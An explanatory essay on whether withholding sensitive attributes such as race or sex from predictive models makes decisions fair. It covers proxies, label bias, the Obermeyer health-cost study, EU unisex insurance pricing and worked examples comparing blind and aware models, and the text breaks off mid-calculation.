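# Does Withholding Sensitive Attributes from a Model Make Its Decisions Fair?

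## What it means to withhold a sensitive attribute

Fairness through unawareness is the view that a predictive model is fair if it does not take a sensitive attribute as an input. Such a model is called blind, while a model that receives the attribute is called aware. Sensitive attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex and age, that people usually think it wrong to base decisions on and that the law often forbids using. The view appeals to common sense because a bank can hardly mark an applicant down for her race if its formula does not include race.

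*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the example of a judge who must decide whether to release a defendant before trial or detain them. The court knows some facts about the defendant, called inputs, such as age, the charge, earlier arrests and perhaps sex and race. Its files on past defendants contain the same facts and a recorded outcome, such as whether the police arrested the person again before trial. A statistical model learns from those files to predict a new defendant's risk of that outcome from the inputs. The court then picks a threshold, the predicted risk at which the decision changes from release to detention. If the threshold is 20%, the court releases a defendant whose predicted risk is 15%.

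The judge wants to know who would commit a crime, but the files record only whom the police arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A model that learns from arrests can then overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups in this way is called label bias.

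A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. If the police rearrest 200 of every 1,000 men and 100 of every 1,000 women, the base rates are 20% and 10%. Calibration within groups means that predicted risks match outcome rates in each group. For example, among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% of the men and about 10% of the women should go on to have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when calibration fails, a judge has a reason to read the same score differently for a man and for a woman.

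### The formal condition

Split the inputs into a sensitive part *s* and everything else, *u*, and let *d*(*s*, *u*) be the decision, with 1 for detention and 0 for release. Unawareness requires that

*d*(*s*, *u*) = *d*(*s*′, *u*) for every *u* and every pair of values *s* and *s*′.

Two people who match on the other features must get the same decision. If a man and a woman are both 24, face the same charge and have the same two earlier arrests, either both go home or both stay in jail.

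Corbett-Davies and Goel state the condition in essentially this form. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, put it in words, saying that the algorithm must not explicitly use any protected attribute in making the decision. Their version restricts the model's inputs, while the equation restricts its outputs. A model that does not take *s* as an input satisfies both. A model that does take *s* can still satisfy the equation, but only if *s* happens to change nobody's decision. An advantage of the equation is that an outsider can test it. For systems whose workings an auditor cannot inspect, *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) recommends checking whether records that differ only in the attribute get the same output.

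The condition applies to the threshold as well as the score. A court violates it if it computes risk without regard to sex but then detains men at 20% and women at 25%. The condition doesn't restrict how people who differ in *u* are treated relative to each other, or what *u* may contain. *u* can therefore include a proxy, which is a permitted input that carries information about the attribute, such as a postcode or a first name.

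Some definitions are stricter. The one in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also excludes the attribute from training, and Corbett-Davies and Goel mention several proposals that would also restrict proxies. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves use the weaker definition because they think that leaving out any information, sensitive or not, can lead to discriminatory decisions.

### Where the idea came from

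Computer scientists took up the idea of withholding sensitive attributes mainly to reject it. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that software extracts from past decisions, such as credit decisions. They called removing all discriminatory attributes a naive approach and showed that it is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available.

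Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of the work, explains why with an example from New York. In credit records that do not include race, 95% of people from one neighbourhood are in the bad credit class, compared with 25% in the city as a whole. Census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Suppose 100 applicants from the neighbourhood mirror its residents, so that 80 are Black. Only five of the 100 are outside the bad credit class. Even if all five are Black, the other 75 Black applicants, or about 94% of the 80, are in it. An auditor can therefore combine the credit records with the census data to derive a rate for Black applicants that is more than 3.7 times the city's.

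In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called withholding a sensitive attribute "fairness through blindness". In an appendix listing forms of discrimination, they described how this defence fails when someone replaces an explicit test for group membership with a test that is equivalent in practice. They wrote that deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide homosexuality, and cited an informal study that used the preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

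The "awareness" in their title is easy to misread. It does not mean that a model should take race as an input. It refers to a measure of distance, *d*(*x*, *y*), which records how much two people differ for the task at hand, for instance in creditworthiness. A fair classifier *M* gives each person a set of chances of the possible outcomes, and it must satisfy

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

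where *D* measures how far apart two people's chances are. Similar people must get similar chances. If a regulator set the distance to zero for any two people who match on *u*, the rule would require unawareness. But the regulator could also choose a distance that takes group membership into account, and Dwork and colleagues compare this to the practice, in some college admissions offices, of adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. The burden of the argument moves to the choice of distance, which they admit is among the hardest parts of their scheme to justify.

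Withholding sensitive attributes is now called "fairness through unawareness." The name appears in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which dismisses the idea in one sentence as ineffective, citing Pedreschi and colleagues. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2020) also opposes the practice, but reports that many legal standards still require sensitive attributes to be removed from data.

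### Input, training and audit

A sensitive attribute can be used to make decisions, to train the model or to audit the results. People who disagree about unawareness often misunderstand each other because they have different uses in mind.

The plainest case is use in the decision, where the court enters the defendant's sex and the model returns a risk that may depend on it. Developers can also use the attribute in training to shape a model that will never receive it. For example, they might penalize any gap between the detention rates of men and women while fitting the model to past cases, then deliver a formula with no entry for sex. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods "disparate learning processes". These methods use the features, outcomes and group membership of past cases to produce a model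 that needs only the features of a new case. The finished model is blind by Kusner and colleagues' definition but not by the stricter one that covers training.

An audit comes afterwards and compares scores, decisions and outcomes between groups, which requires some knowledge of who belongs to which group. This use of the attribute differs from the others. The fairness criteria that Hardt and colleagues propose, for example, depend only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the outcome and the attribute, so an auditor applying them needs to know each person's group but not the other inputs or the formula. Dwork and colleagues likewise observe that one can certify a classifier as fair using data that the classifier does not have.

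Withholding the attribute from one use therefore does not withhold it from the others. A court can drop sex from the risk score and keep it in the case files for a yearly check. A lender that never collects race can neither use it as an input nor check its decisions against it directly, so its auditors must get race from elsewhere, as in the New York example, which uses the census. Ruf and Detyniecki similarly point out that redlining, the practice of refusing services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is hard to detect without the sensitive attribute. Collecting the attribute has drawbacks too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accepts that finding discrimination sometimes requires the attribute, but calls for a prior review of the purpose, who has access and how long the data will be kept. A company's statement that it "does not use race"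 is incomplete unless we know which of these uses it has given up.

### What "not sufficient" and "not necessary" claim

Unawareness is sufficient for fairness if every blind model is fair, and necessary if every fair model is blind. Both claims look easy to refute, since one unfair blind model would disprove the first and one fair aware model would disprove the second.

Kusner and colleagues give an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. Fitting a linear model to both colour and race avoids this, because the race term cancels the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression.

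The example is invented, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Estimating how often requires real data, preferably from the same kind of model fitted twice to the same cases, once with the attribute and once without. A blind model in one city and an aware model in another may differ for reasons unrelated to blindness. Even a good comparison is evidence only about its own setting. Withholding the attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness, but this does not imply that an aware model is usually the better choice.

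All of this presupposes a standard of fairness, and much of the disagreement is about which standard to use. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, sort definitions by whether they concern treatment (the process) or impact (the results), and they place unawareness under treatment. If fairness just means not classifying people by race, then unawareness is necessary and sufficient for fairness by definition. Data on error rates could not refute that position, and the dispute over it is moral.

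However, judging by process does not always favour the blind model. Kusner and colleagues consider a price fair to a driver if it would have been the same had the driver belonged to another race, with everything that race influences, including the choice of car, changed to match. Gajane and Pechenizkiy class this as a standard of treatment too, and the blind insurer fails it.

Judging by results raises a different difficulty because several standards conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who go on to have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. They prove that no scoring method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

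The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *m* be a group's base rate, *a* the average score of its members who have the outcome, and *b* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

*m* = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*.

The other two conditions make *a* and *b* the same for both groups. With *a* and *b* fixed, only one base rate *m* solves the equation, so two groups with different base rates cannot both satisfy it unless prediction is perfect (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0).

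The result holds whether or not the scores are computed with the attribute. A gap of this kind between groups is therefore weak evidence against withholding the attribute itself, since a calibrated model that uses the attribute would also show some gap whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Miscalibration is stronger evidence if adding the attribute corrects it.

### Four legal terms

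In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It includes both decisions openly based on the characteristic and deliberate discrimination through a proxy, such as literacy tests for voters.

Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement sharply limited the number of eligible Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

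Anticlassification is the principle that nobody should sort people by protected characteristics, whatever the result. US constitutional law draws on this principle a good deal, since courts are suspicious of government decisions explicitly based on race or sex.

Antisubordination is the principle that decisions should not worsen the position of disadvantaged groups, even if avoiding that requires taking group membership into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite scholars who find an unstated concern for it in court rulings, and others who think judges' support for it is declining.

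Computer scientists often use "disparate treatment" to mean only that a model takes the attribute as an input, and "disparate impact" to mean only that decision rates differ between groups. Lipton and colleagues prefer "treatment disparity" and "impact disparity", to avoid confusion with legal findings. A designer can still use a blind model to commit disparate treatment in the legal sense by choosing proxies on purpose. A difference in decision rates is lawful if the employer can justify the requirement that causes it. Disparate treatment is illegal by definition, but Lipton and colleagues regard the legal status of treatment disparity, and so of aware models, as open to debate.

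## Why a model can treat groups unequally without seeing the attribute

A court that drops race from its risk score usually keeps the defendant's address, employment history and criminal record, all of which may differ between races. Its model satisfies unawareness but can still give one race much higher scores than another. The best-known reason is that features like these can act as proxies for race. A model can also treat groups unequally because it predicts the wrong outcome or because it learned from unfair human decisions. These problems often occur together.

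### How weak proxies combine

Take two groups of equal size, A and B, that differ on 11 yes/no features, such as whether a person rents their home or has a driving licence. Each feature is present in 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Within each group the features are independent, so knowing one does not help predict another. If we guess that a person with a given feature belongs to A and a person without it belongs to B, we are right 70% of the time.

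We do much better by counting. Guess A for anyone with at least six of the 11 features, and B for everyone else. For a member of A, the guess is right with probability

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92, summing over *k* = 6, 7, …, 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from 11. By symmetry, the figure for B is the same.

Counting works because individual exceptions tend to cancel out. Members of A have 7.7 of the features on average and members of B have 3.3, with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 in each group. As we add features, the distance between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while the spread grows only with its square root, so for many people the guess is close to certain. Each feature a person has multiplies the odds that they belong to A by 7/3, and each one they lack divides those odds by 7/3. Someone with eight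 features who lacks the other three has odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, of belonging to A.

Fitting a model means choosing weights that reproduce the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes differ between the groups for reasons that the other inputs do not capture, putting some weight on each of the 11 features improves the fit, even if the model never predicts anyone's group.

Many real inputs are stronger proxies than these. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), excerpted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, note that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that a person's vocabulary may reveal their upbringing or gender. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which at launch excluded predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities.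 Kilbertus cautions that outsiders often do not know how such systems work. Still, a rule that uses only ZIP codes could produce this pattern.

Such clues are especially hard to remove from written text. An employer can delete a candidate's name and every "she" from an application before a language model reads it, but the candidate's dialect, degree subject and hobbies remain. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* suggests that dialect may be the most important feature to examine when auditing software that flags toxic language. Job titles can also hint at a person's sex. Kilbertus cites research on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from large collections of text. In popular embeddings, "man" is related to "computer programmer" much as "woman" is to "homemaker".

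Researchers sometimes use the same leakage to check a model for bias. When they have no record of people's gender, they may train a separate classifier to infer it from the other inputs and measure bias using the inferred labels. According to the survey, this check can overstate or understate the bias if the inferred labels are poor.

### Why deleting proxies seldom works

Deleting some of the proxies as well may still leave enough information to infer the group. In the example, deleting two of the 11 features lowers the accuracy of the count only from 92% to 90%. Deleting four lowers it to 87%, and deleting eight to 78%. Real features overlap (a person's postcode and school contain some of the same information), so 11 of them would identify a group less well than 11 independent ones. But real files often hold hundreds or thousands of inputs, and nobody can tell by looking which combinations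 of them track race.

Deleting inputs also discards information that the decision needs. A lender who deletes income because it differs between men and women loses one of the best guides to whether an applicant can repay. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in a comment that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, discuss a judge's use of previous offences in parole decisions. The number of offences may reflect racial bias in policing, but it may also be informative about the prisoner. They call this a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data. A designer who deleted every input that differs at all between groups might have none left, and the model would then predict the same risk for everybody.

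### Learning from unfair decisions

An employer that wants to automate hiring has a record of whom its managers hired, but rarely one of who would have done the job well. A model that predicts whom the managers would hire will imitate their decisions.

The 11 features show how the imitation survives the removal of the attribute. Suppose that A and B were equally qualified, but that managers hired 60% of applicants from A and 40% from B, and that the features made no further difference. The best blind prediction of an applicant's chance of being hired is then

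40% + 20% × (the probability that the applicant belongs to A, given the features).

Averaged over each group, this comes to about 58% for A and 42% for B. The blind model has reproduced about 15 of the 20 percentage points by which the managers favoured A. With only one of the 11 features, it would have reproduced about three.

A threshold can widen the gap considerably. Suppose the employer now hires everyone whose predicted chance exceeds 50%. Those are the applicants with six or more of the features, so the employer hires 92% of A and 8% of B. The gap grows from 20 points in the old decisions to 84 points. An aware model with the same threshold would hire all of A and nobody from B, so withholding the attribute helps here, but not enough to make the result fair.

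In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulate a less extreme case. The applicants have only two features, experience and gender, and the outcome is whether the company hired them. Women make up about a third of the applicants and tend to have less experience. A model that uses both features selects a group that is 27% female. Retraining the model without gender lowers the share of women to 17% and accuracy from 77% to 74%.

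The original model gave men a negative weight, which offset their greater average experience. Removing gender removes this correction, so the blind model weighs women's experience incorrectly. The simulation is a poor test of how past prejudice passes through a blind model, because in its records women were hired with less experience than men. It does show that removing gender in order to help women can hurt them instead.

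### Predicting cost instead of illness

The most important real case comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The health system treats this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needs.

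At a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, using data from 2013 to 2015. They linked each patient's score to later costs and to medical records showing how ill the patient was. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

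Black patients with a given score were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

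Both findings can hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The average difference is $1,801 per year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder for some patients to get care even with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination by doctors may contribute. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore understate Black patients' illness. This is label bias if the score is meant to measure need. If a health system only wants to save money, cost is the right thing to predict, and any objection would be to that goal rather than to the choice of label.

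To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm might not achieve the same increase, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which an algorithm has to predict.

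A second experiment tested algorithms that a hospital could use. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the outcome each model predicted. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. Their share was 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. The group it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

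The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed its findings. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an outcome that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer's study is strong evidence that withholding race does not make a model fair, but not that the model should have received race, since the repaired model did not receive it either. Adding race to the original algorithm would probably have changed little because it already predicted costs about equally well for both groups, although the researchers did need data on race to discover the problem.

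### Car insurance after the Test-Achats ruling

European insurers are a rare example of an entire industry that had to stop using a sensitive attribute on a fixed date. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states make an exception where sound statistics showed that sex affected the risk. On 1 March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. Insurers could still use other risk factors, such as the type of car.

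*Gender and insurance* (2011), by the consultancy Oxera, had explained what would happen to those factors. In its example, women with 3-litre cars pay £2,000 for insurance and men pay £3,000, and 70% of the drivers of these cars are men. If the insurer may not use sex, it has to charge everyone with a 3-litre car £2,700 to cover its costs. Suppose 1-litre cars cost half as much to insure for either sex, 70% of their drivers are women, and there are equally many cars of each size.

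| Pricing rule | 1-litre car | 3-litre car | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's price before the ban | £1,000 | £2,000 | 2.00 |
| Men's price before the ban | £1,500 | £3,000 | 2.00 |
| One price for each engine size | £1,150 | £2,700 | 2.35 |
| Average of the women's and men's prices | £1,250 | £2,500 | 2.00 |

A 3-litre car is twice as expensive to insure as a 1-litre car for any given driver, but the insurer now charges 2.35 times as much. The extra comes from the higher share of men among drivers of large cars. Engine size has become a partial stand-in for sex, although the insurer didn't intend this. The prices in the last row of the table avoid the problem by averaging over the sexes in the same proportions for both engines. They bring in slightly too little money, so the insurer would have to raise both by about 2.7%.

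Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2015), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, looked for this effect in a car insurer's data. They compared the usual industry approach, which omits sex from the pricing formula, with a benchmark that removes the direct effect of sex without letting the other factors adjust to replace it. They concluded that proxy effects would probably influence prices for younger and older drivers. This method gives better evidence than comparing average premiums, because men may pay more for reasons unrelated to proxies. For example, a man who drives a more powerful car would pay more even if omitting sex had not changed the weight given to engine size.

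The ban affected premiums in Britain, though reports differ on how much. Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013) reports that the gap between men's and women's premiums shrank from 14% to 2%, and that premiums for women aged 17 and 18 rose by 50%. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reports a much smaller rise for women aged 17 to 19.

*Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules* reports a larger gap, using averages from the comparison site comparethemarket. In January 2013 the averages were £592 for men and £494 for women, a difference of almost 20%, while Uswitch found 2% for the same month. By the summer of 2017 the averages were £821 and £649. The sites have different customers and may not adjust for the same things, so it is unclear from these figures whether the gap closed and then reopened. In early 2025,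 however, applicants who chose the title "Mr" still got higher quotes on average than others of the same age, according to Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, even though two comparison sites confirmed that insurers do not use the title directly.

Occupation is an obvious candidate for a proxy for sex, and the law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that relying on it more heavily could amount to unlawful indirect discrimination. *Men 'pay £121' more for car insurance than women* reports an analysis of nearly 15 million enquiries, in which men were 84% more likely than women to work in jobs with an average premium of £500 or more. This is consistent with insurers using occupation as a proxy but does not confirm it. A job can have a high average premium because the people who do it are young or own expensive cars, and the analysis does not show that insurers gave occupation more weight after the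 ban.

A better test would compare quotes for the same driver in different jobs before and after the ruling. Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2014), in *Surprising Selection Effects in the UK Car Insurance Market*, collected such quotes in June 2012 and June 2013. The jobs included civil engineer, held overwhelmingly by men, and social service manager, held overwhelmingly by women. But they were studying why basic cover cost more than comprehensive cover, and did not test whether occupation had replaced sex. They also point out that Britain changed its law on injury claims in April 2013, which may have lowered premiums and makes differences between the two years harder to interpret.

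Insurers can build proxies for ethnicity in the same way. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study of a motor insurer's customers, in which standard pricing models would overcharge young members of one minority ethnic group compared with prices that ethnicity did not influence directly or indirectly. The researchers propose predicting risk from all characteristics, including ethnicity, and then averaging ethnicity out, much as the last row of the table does with sex.

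### The same removal in four public services

The insurance figures come from a changing market. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) instead compares models fitted to the same cases with and without the attribute, for four public-policy problems. In each, an organisation can help only a limited number of people, properties or projects and wants to pick those at highest risk. For example, a county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people who were likely to return to jail.

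The researchers trained many kinds of model on earlier years and tested them on later ones. They measured fairness by comparing recall between groups. In the Kansas case, recall is the share of people returning to jail who had been on the model's list of 500. If recall is 40% for white people and 20% for Black people, the programme misses 60% of the white people it could have helped and 80% of the Black people.

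| Setting | Predicted outcome | Attribute | Number of inputs | Effect of removal on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | Race | 3,465 | Slightly worse |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Safety violation within a year | Median income | 1,657 | None |
| School support, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | Age relative to grade | 220 | Somewhat better |
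| School crowdfunding, US | Project not fully funded in four months | Poverty level | 319 | Somewhat better |

Removing the sensitive attribute did not eliminate the disparity in any of the four settings. In El Salvador, the improvement came with a moderate fall in precision, the share of selected students who did not return. Lamba and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on removal to make a model fairer, though their results also show that removal does not always make a model less fair.

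Only the Kansas case concerned race, and none concerned sex, so the study provides little evidence about how often removal helps with the attributes that people most want to withhold. It also does not establish why removal helped in some settings and not others. One possibility is that more inputs provide more weak proxies, which make the missing attribute easier to reconstruct. Consistent with this, removal helped in the two settings with a few hundred inputs and failed in the two with more than a thousand. But four settings are too few to confirm the explanation, and they also differed in the attribute, the outcome and the number of past cases.

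## How leaving the attribute out makes predictions wrong for a group

Proxies, badly chosen outcomes and prejudiced past decisions make a blind model unfair through the data it still uses. The model can also go wrong because the attribute is missing. Even with accurate records and unlimited data, it misjudges a group's risk whenever the attribute would have helped to predict the outcome.

### Why a blind model predicts an average

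Among defendants with the same features *u*, such as age, charge and criminal record, let *p* be the share who are women. Let *M* be the men's risk of rearrest, meaning the rate at which these men are rearrested, and *W* the women's.

A blind model has to give all these people the same number. The number with the smallest average squared error is the rearrest rate of the whole set, so an ideal blind model predicts

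(1 − *p*)*M* + *pW*.

This is the average of the two risks, weighted by each group's share. Subtracting each group's own risk gives the errors:

error for women = (1 − *p*)(*M* − *W*)

error for men = −*p*(*M* − *W*).

Each group's error is the other group's share of the data times the difference between the two groups' risks. If men have the higher risk, the model overstates the women's risk and understates the men's, and the error is larger for the smaller group. Suppose the men's risk is 30%, the women's is 18%, and women make up a tenth of the data. The blind model predicts 28.8% for everybody, which is 10.8 percentage points too high for the women and 1.2 points too low for the men.

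The size of a group's error depends on its share of the people with the same features, not its share of the population. If women are a small minority of all defendants but a majority of those facing a particular charge, the error is larger for the men facing that charge.

Leaving out age or earlier arrests would cause the same averaging, because the derivation does not depend on sex being a sensitive attribute. But when the omitted attribute is sensitive, the resulting errors differ between groups that discrimination law tries to protect.

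### A thousand defendants with the same record

Suppose that 500 men and 500 women have identical records, but the men's risk of rearrest is 30% and the women's is 18%. If the court released everyone, the police would rearrest 150 men and 90 women, or 240 of the 1,000 people, so an ideal blind model gives everyone a risk of 24%. If the court detains people whose predicted risk is above 20%, it detains all 1,000. An aware model predicts 30% for the men and 18% for the women, so the court releases the women.

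The blind model leads the court to break its own standard when it detains the women. With a threshold of 20%, the court is willing to detain up to four people who would have stayed out of trouble for each rearrest it prevents. Detaining the men meets this standard, since 350 of them would have stayed out of trouble and 150 would have been rearrested, a ratio of 2.3 to one. For the women the ratio is 410 to 90, or about 4.6 to one, which is above the limit.

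The blind model predicts a 24% rearrest rate across all 1,000 defendants, which matches the actual rate, so checking it on the whole group would not reveal the problem. An auditor would find the error only by checking men and women separately, which would show that the model is not calibrated within each group. Adding sex to the model corrects this.

A single threshold on blind scores can also amount to two thresholds on actual risk. Suppose men's risk is 12 percentage points higher than women's at every level of criminal record, and half the people at each level are women. Every woman's blind score is then six points above her risk, and every man's is six points below his. Detaining everyone who scores above 20% therefore means detaining women whose risk is above 14% and men whose risk is above 26%. To the complaint that sex-specific scores hold men and women to different standards, Corbett-Davies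 and Goel reply that one can say the same of blind scores, perhaps more persuasively.

### When the same input means different things

A model that is given the attribute can correct a difference like this by adding a constant, such as 12 points for every man. A constant is not enough if an input predicts the outcome better in one group than in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of subgroup validity, a term they credit to Ayres (2002).

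*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives a hypothetical example. Black and white residents of a city commit crimes at the same rate, and the police arrest everyone who commits one, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. A court wants to predict which defendants will miss their hearings. A model that isn't given race has to weigh an earlier arrest the same for everyone, even though it is weaker evidence of past crime for a Black defendant. The model therefore generally overestimates the risk that Black defendants will miss their hearings.

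A made-up example shows why a constant cannot fix this. Suppose everyone starts with a 10% risk of missing court and each real offence adds 10 percentage points. An earlier arrest then adds 10 points for a white defendant but only five, on average, for a Black defendant. Suppose also equal numbers of Black and white defendants have zero, two and four earlier arrests. The last two columns of the table give the predictions of the best-fitting straight-line model that adds a constant for race but gives arrests the same weight in both groups.

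| Earlier arrests | White risk | Black risk | Blind prediction | White, with constant | Black, with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 35% |

The constant makes the average prediction right for each race but leaves errors at both ends. If the court's threshold for detention is 33%, it should release Black defendants with four arrests, whose risk is 30%, but both the blind model and the model with a constant lead it to detain them.

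The remedy is to let the weight on arrests differ by race:

risk = *a* + *bx* + *cg* + *dxg*,

where *x* is the number of earlier arrests and *g* is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones. The constant is *c*, and *d* changes the weight on each arrest. In this example *a* and *b* are both 10 points, *c* is zero and *d* is −5 points, so the entire correction lies in the term that a simple constant leaves out. Fitting a separate model to each group has the same effect.

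*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* also describes a hypothetical firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers give every woman the lowest possible rating. A blind model treats the women's low ratings as a sign of poor performance, while an aware model can learn to ignore them. Adding a constant to the women's predictions might be enough here, because identical ratings cannot distort comparisons among women. If the managers instead rated women at random, the model would need a separate weight for women's ratings.

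A model that uses the same weights for every group is especially likely to make wrong predictions about minorities, because minimising its total error mostly means fitting the majority. Haeri and Zweig illustrate this in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification* with artificial data on job applicants, in which years of experience distinguish the suitable men and university grades distinguish the suitable women. A single straight-line rule classifies 97% of the men correctly but only 64% of the women, who are the smaller group. Using a separate rule for each sex classifies everyone correctly.

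Haeri and Zweig constructed the data so that separate rules for men and women would work perfectly, so we can't infer anything about real hiring from the size of the gain. Some of the blind model's error comes from using a straight line to separate suitable from unsuitable candidates. A more flexible blind model could do better, except where men and women with the same grades and experience differ in suitability.

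Other inputs can sometimes replace the sensitive attribute. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* compares two college applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT. One comes from a Chicago suburb where the median family income is $145,000, and the other from a violent city neighbourhood where it is under $20,000. The same score plausibly represents more effort and persistence from the second applicant. A college could allow for this by using family income and school quality, without using race. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise accept that additional inputs can sometimes reduce or remove miscalibration. Adding the attribute is the most direct remedy, but a designer who wants to avoid it can look for inputs that explain the difference between groups.

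### When withholding the attribute does little or no harm

If *M* equals *W* for everyone who matches on the other features, both errors are zero and the blind model predicts as well as one that uses the attribute. This can happen even when base rates differ. Suppose defendants with a light record have a 10% risk and those with a heavy record have a 30% risk, whatever their sex. If 75% of men and 25% of women have heavy records, the base rates are 25% for men and 15% for women, but a model that uses only the record still predicts the right risk for both. Two groups can also have equal base rates and differ in risk at every level of record, if the group with the higher risk at each level tends to have lighter records. A designer therefore cannot determine from base rates alone whether withholding the attribute is safe.

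An error in the prediction also changes a decision only if it moves someone across the threshold. For the 1,000 defendants, the choice of model matters at thresholds between 18% and 30%:

| Threshold | With the blind model | With the aware model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Detain all 1,000 | Detain all 1,000 |
| 20% | Detain all 1,000 | Detain the 500 men |
| 25% | Release all 1,000 | Detain the 500 men |
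| 35% | Release all 1,000 | Release all 1,000 |

At a 20% threshold the blind model is harsher on women, and at 25% it is more lenient towards men. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) finds the same pattern in diabetes screening, where a race-blind model gives the wrong recommendation only for patients whose risk is fairly close to the screening threshold. When the prediction itself sets a price, as in insurance, every error changes what a customer pays, even if the error is small.

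Strong proxies shrink the error too. Suppose that the files of the 1,000 defendants also contain the 11 yes/no features from the earlier example, each present in 70% of the men and 30% of the women but otherwise unrelated to rearrest. The ideal blind prediction for each defendant becomes

18% + 12% × (the probability that the defendant is a man, given the features).

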